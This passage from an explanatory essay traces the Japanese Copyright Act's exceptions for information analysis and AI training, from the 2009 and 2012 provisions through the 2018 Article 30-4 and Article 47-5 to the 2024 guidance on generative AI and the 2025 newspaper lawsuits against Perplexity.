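Category C restated the 2009 justification for computer analysis in general terms. If the legislature had enacted it in that form, former Article 47-7 would have been largely redundant. But the Subdivision wanted the law to show fairly clearly what it allowed, and the category was narrowed during drafting. Kumano and Ito (2012), in *平成２４年著作権法改正* ("The 2012 Copyright Act Amendment"), match it with the 2012 Article 30-4, which covered only the use of published works in tests for developing technology that records or otherwise uses works. This allowed engineers to record programmes to test video equipment, which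 no earlier exception had covered.

A separate provision, Article 47-9, covered background processing for online services, such as a video site converting uploads to a single file format. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the amendment on 20 June 2012, according to Uenuma's (2013) *平成２４年著作権法改正について* ("On the 2012 Copyright Act Amendment"). Both provisions took effect on 1 January 2013, and former Article 47-7 did not change. By August 2017 the Act had 34 articles of exceptions, 11 of them added in 2009 or 2012, according to Okumura's (2017) *著作権法制の明日* ("The Future of Copyright Law").

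### From 112 requests to the 2017 report

Industry continued to ask for changes to the law. In May 2015 the chair of an electronics industry association's copyright committee presented 12 examples of new businesses and a proposal for flexible exceptions (Sakakibara, 2015, *著作権分科会に提出した活用ビジネス12の具体例と柔軟性のある規定の提案*, "Twelve Business Examples Submitted to the Copyright Subdivision and a Proposal for Flexible Provisions"). In July the Agency asked the public which uses the law should permit and received 112 requests.

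Akiyama, who had worked on the 2009 amendment, returned to the Agency for this one and later described the process in a lecture, *平成30年改正の概要と立法過程* (2019) ("Outline and Legislative Process of the 2018 Amendment"). Akiyama thought that people in earlier debates had treated fair use as a goal in itself, without asking what it was for. This time a working team assessed each request for clarity, justification and priority. The priorities included services that search books or broadcasts, services that analyse information, background copying in computer systems, and reverse engineering. Translation services were also on the list, but the eventual Act did nothing for them, as Maeda, a legal scholar at Kobe University, points out in a talk, *柔軟な権利制限規定について* (2019) ("On the Flexible Exceptions").

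The Subdivision then investigated whether a fair use clause would work in Japan, partly through a survey sent to about 3,700 companies. Its objections were mostly practical:

- About 80% of companies would start a new business only if they were certain, or very nearly certain, that it was legal. An open-ended clause would not give them that certainty.
- Many people did not understand copyright well, so a vague clause could lead to more careless infringement.
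- Suing often cost rights holders more than they recovered. The Recording Industry Association of Japan was spending about 100 million yen a year on infringement and recovering about 3 million in damages.
- Infringement can be a crime, and criminal law has to be clear. The Subdivision also thought that elected legislators, not courts, should settle politically contested questions.

The first objection is weaker than it looks, because Akiyama also reported that about 20% of companies could use a clause like fair use, and those companies might be enough to produce most of the new services. The Subdivision had better reason to reject the popular claim that copyright law had let Google take over the Japanese search market. It found no good evidence for this, although the legal risk to search servers had been one of the arguments for the 2009 amendment.

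Rights holders commented on a draft in March 2017. In *法制・基本問題小委員会「中間まとめ」への意見* ("Opinion on the Legal Committee's Interim Report"), the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association (2017) feared that others would free-ride on expensive reporting, and wanted clear exceptions limited to cases of strong public need. The Japan Book Publishers Association said that small changes to existing exceptions could meet most of the requests, but accepted that a somewhat flexible provision would have some benefit.

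In its April 2017 report, the Subdivision chose a middle course in which an exception's flexibility would depend on how much the use could harm rights holders. Uses that normally do no harm would get a highly flexible exception, and uses that do slight harm would get a fairly flexible one. The legislature would continue to write specific rules for uses that compete with the market for works but serve a public purpose, such as education.

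The Cabinet sent the bill to the Diet on 23 February 2018. The Diet passed it on 18 May as Act No. 30 of 2018, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2019. Akiyama said that business groups supported the bill, and that rights holders' organisations disliked fair use but did not reject the government's plan.

### Why the old clause was not enough

The most general reason for reform was that the law had a closed list of narrow exceptions, which critics said discouraged similar uses that it did not mention. Sawada's *著作権法の一部を改正する法律（平成30年改正）の概要* ("Outline of the 2018 Act", 2018) and the Agency's guidance both give this explanation. Sawada was a lawyer on secondment to the Agency but wrote in a personal capacity.

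Akiyama gave two reasons that concerned former Article 47-7 itself. The article allowed only recording and adaptation, so people doubted that they could supply their data to anyone else. It also required "statistical" analysis, and some people worried that this excluded deep learning. Akiyama thought such problems were bound to arise when drafters fit a provision exactly to the needs they know about.

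The restriction on sharing seems to have been the more serious problem, because giving data to another company was harder to defend under the old clause than deep learning was. According to STORIA, most lawyers already thought the old clause covered deep learning, so deleting the word "statistical" mainly removed a doubt. That doubt apparently arose because deep learning relies on algebra and geometry, which SOFTIC lists among the kinds of analysis that the new wording covers.

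Another gap concerned services that show people part of a work. Akiyama's example was software that compares a student's essay with a large collection of papers and displays matching passages. Former Article 47-7 could cover copying the papers for comparison but not displaying the passages, and the 2009 search-engine exception covered only searches for material on the internet.

The legislature repealed the old clause, although amending it could have fixed these problems. Sawada explained that if a specific exception stood beside a general one with the same rationale, a court might infer that anything missing from the specific exception was meant to stay illegal.

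### The old and new wording

The new Article 30-4 took over both former Article 47-7 and the 2012 Article 30-4. For analysis, the main differences are these:

| | Former Article 47-7 | Article 30-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Information analysis | Any purpose other than enjoying the thoughts or sentiments expressed in a work; information analysis is an example |
| Means | By computer | By computer or by hand |
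| Kind of analysis | Comparison, classification or other statistical analysis of extracted elements | The same, without "statistical" |
| Amount of material | Many works or a large amount of other information | The same for the analysis example; no minimum under the general test |
| Permitted acts | Recording and adaptation | Use in any way |
| Extent | As far as necessary | As far as necessary |
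| Exclusion | Database works made for analysts | Uses that unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner |

The Japanese text of Article 30-4 no longer contains the word "statistical", but CRIC's English translation still refers to "other statistical analysis", so readers of the English version can easily miss this change.

Because the 2018 amendment dropped the words "by computer", a researcher can now photocopy newspaper articles and code them by hand. The Agency reasoned that people who analyse works manually without seeking to enjoy them do no more harm than a program does.

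The requirement for a large amount of information did not change, but the Agency has since explained that a single piece of music can meet it, because the piece contains a large amount of information in the form of sounds. If this is right, a scholar who counts the words in one novel is safe under the present law. The scholar was probably safe under the old clause too, since it used the same phrase, but nobody could have relied on the Agency's explanation before 2019.

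### Non-enjoyment as the general test

Article 30-4 states a general rule and gives three examples: testing technology, information analysis, and processing in which no human perceives the work's expression. A use that matches none of the examples is still lawful if it satisfies the general rule. The legislature therefore made the idea behind the 2009 exception the general rule.

The Agency reasons that people pay for works to satisfy an intellectual or emotional want, so a use that does not serve this want does not take away paying customers. Only humans can enjoy a work in this sense, so AI training does not count as enjoyment.

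A court would look at the circumstances as well as what the user claims. The Agency gave the example of a company that invites the public to a film screening and says it is developing technology to create moving images that affect people emotionally. The audience would be enjoying the film, so the exception would not apply.

Article 30-4 is harder to apply when a use has several purposes. The Agency holds that the article does not apply if any of them is enjoyment, even a minor one. A shop that plays a film so that customers can compare televisions therefore needs permission, since it knows that some of them will simply watch the film. Maeda describes an objection to this position from Onoda, a member of the Diet, who asked whether an engineer developing an AI system that plays music has enjoyed the work if he or she happens to be moved by it. Onoda wanted the law to consider only the main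 purpose. Maeda's answer is more convincing. Because the article refers to purpose, enjoyment does not matter if nobody was aiming at it.

The 2018 amendment also loosened the rule on reusing copies. Article 49 used to apply to any use of a stored copy outside analysis, but now applies only to uses whose purpose is enjoyment. A laboratory that recorded television programmes for speech research can use the same recordings to test a new video recorder, but its staff still can't watch them for entertainment.

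### Showing excerpts with the results

Article 30-4 could not cover the plagiarism checker, because readers may enjoy the passages it displays. Article 47-5 covers it instead. That article replaced the search-engine exception and extended it to services that analyse information by computer and provide the results.

Such a service may show parts of works that are already available to the public, under several conditions:

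- The excerpt must accompany a result. A plagiarism checker can show a matching passage as evidence for its finding, but a website that merely lists an author's books cannot add extracts from them.
- The use must be minor, judged by the proportion and amount of the work shown and by features such as image resolution. A good purpose does not justify a longer excerpt.
- The operator must not knowingly show material that somebody put online illegally, or unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner. The Agency's examples of possible prejudice are a single definition from a dictionary and the crucial scene of a film, because a small part may be all that the user wants.
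- The operator must protect its database against leaks, provide a contact address, and consult an expert or published commentary on the law, or take similar steps.

Article 47-5 also allows one company to build the database and pass it to another that runs the service. The Cabinet can add kinds of service by order. The Agency asked for suggestions after the Act passed, but by October 2019 it had found none that both needed a new category and fitted the article.

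Internet search services must still respect website owners' instructions to crawlers, which usually take the form of a file called robots.txt. The 2009 exception for information analysis included no such duty, and neither Article 30-4 nor the regulations on analysis services add one.

### The shared disc under the present law

In the earlier example, a firm crawls web pages to train a translation model and gives the text to a partner on a disc. It was doubtful whether former Article 47-7 allowed this, even if the partner also wanted to train a model. Article 30-4 now permits use "in any way", which includes transferring copies. The current Article 47-7, which is unrelated to the former one, lets people transfer copies made under Article 30-4 to the public. It therefore no longer matters whether the partner counts as "the public", or whether one company carries out every step. The firm could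 sell the disc to other AI developers.

The firm still cannot transfer the copies if the partner wants to read the pages, and the partner would be treated as having copied the works again. The Agency says supplying training data is lawful as long as its use is limited to AI development, so a careful firm would put this limit in the contract.

The reform would also have helped Maekawa's team at the national language institute, which wanted to share its corpus with other researchers. The Agency gives the example of a researcher who copies works to trace how a word's spelling has changed, and treats this as a non-enjoyment use. The team could probably now give its texts to linguists for such research without obtaining 24,000 permissions. It would still need permission to put whole chapters online for anyone to read.

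### What happened to the database carve-out

On paper, the new law's proviso restricts analysts more than the old one, which excluded only database works made for them. The new proviso excludes any use that would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", considering the nature and purpose of the work and how the person uses it. The Subdivision and the publishers had wanted a similar general protection in 2009, but the legislature left it out.

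A member of the Diet asked whether everything lawful under the old clause would remain lawful. Nakaoka, answering for the government, said that uses the old clause was meant to cover would still be covered. The Agency later explained that the old clause had no general proviso because nobody expected analysis to harm rights holders, while a provision as broad as Article 30-4 needed one to comply with copyright treaties. But the Agency wrote only that the old uses were "basically" harmless, and its guidance does not bind courts, so an analyst whose copying damaged a new market could not be sure of winning in court.

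Copying the kind of database excluded from the 2009 exception became the main example of unreasonable prejudice. The Agency's test is whether a use conflicts with the market for the work or blocks a potential future one. If a company sells a database work organised for easy analysis, copying it for analysis competes directly with those sales.

The treatment of databases that their makers give away is less clear. The old proviso covered them, but under a test based on markets, copying a free corpus seems harmless. But elsewhere in the guidance, the Agency wrote that the new proviso excludes the databases covered by the old one, without mentioning sales. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and the market test is closer to the wording of the statute.

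Maeda raised a deeper problem. If copyright protects only the chance to be paid for enjoyment, a non-enjoyment use should never harm the owner, so when could the proviso apply? Maeda considered two answers:

1. For some works, the law also protects payment for non-enjoyment uses. This seems to be the government's view.
2. Analysis is the way people enjoy a database made for analysis, so copying it fails the general test before the proviso matters. The proviso is then mainly for cases where copies are very likely to end up being read or watched. This is Maeda's own view.

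Both answers protect the database seller, but the second leaves a newspaper that wants to charge AI developers for its ordinary articles almost no room to argue that the law recognises lost training fees as a harm.

### Generative AI and the proviso

Publishers had little reason to press this point in 2018, but generative AI gave them one. In August 2023, associations representing newspapers, magazines, book publishers and photographers argued in a joint statement that the legislature had written Article 30-4 without foreseeing the harm generative AI could do, and that the proviso was too unclear to protect them. The old justification depended on the results of analysis not competing with the works. A table of word frequencies did not compete with them, but a model trained on illustrations can produce new illustrations for the same customers.

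The official reply came in March 2024, in a document on AI and copyright by a committee of the Copyright Subdivision, *AIと著作権に関する考え方について* ("General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan"). The Agency had consulted on a draft and answered the main points in *「AI と著作権に関する考え方について」（素案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見* ("Main Comments Received on the Draft"). The committee kept Article 30-4 as it was but interpreted its limits in more detail:

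- If a developer trains a model with the aim of making it reproduce creative expression from the training works, enjoyment is one of the purposes and the exception does not apply.
- Competition from works in a similar style is not in itself unreasonable prejudice, because copyright protects expression and not ideas or style. Some members thought it could be.
- If a publisher sells access to a database of articles for analysis, a developer may not be able to avoid paying by copying the same body of articles from the public website.
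- If a website blocks AI crawlers and there is evidence that its owner plans to sell a database for analysis, getting round the block to copy that database may also fall within the proviso.

The last two points extend the old carve-out, which can now protect a database that is not yet on sale. They also give crawler refusals some legal effect, as the Subdivision had wanted in 2009. But the carve-out still protects only databases, which need a creative selection or structure. An illustrator with a few hundred drawings on a personal website would rarely have a qualifying database to sell, so the committee's reply helps large publishers much more than individual artists.

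In August 2025 the Yomiuri Shimbun sued the American company Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court over its AI search service, which answers questions from current articles. The Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun sued later that month, complaining, among other things, that Perplexity had ignored their instructions to crawlers. If Perplexity relies on Article 47-5, the court will have to consider how much of an article a service can repeat before the use stops being minor.
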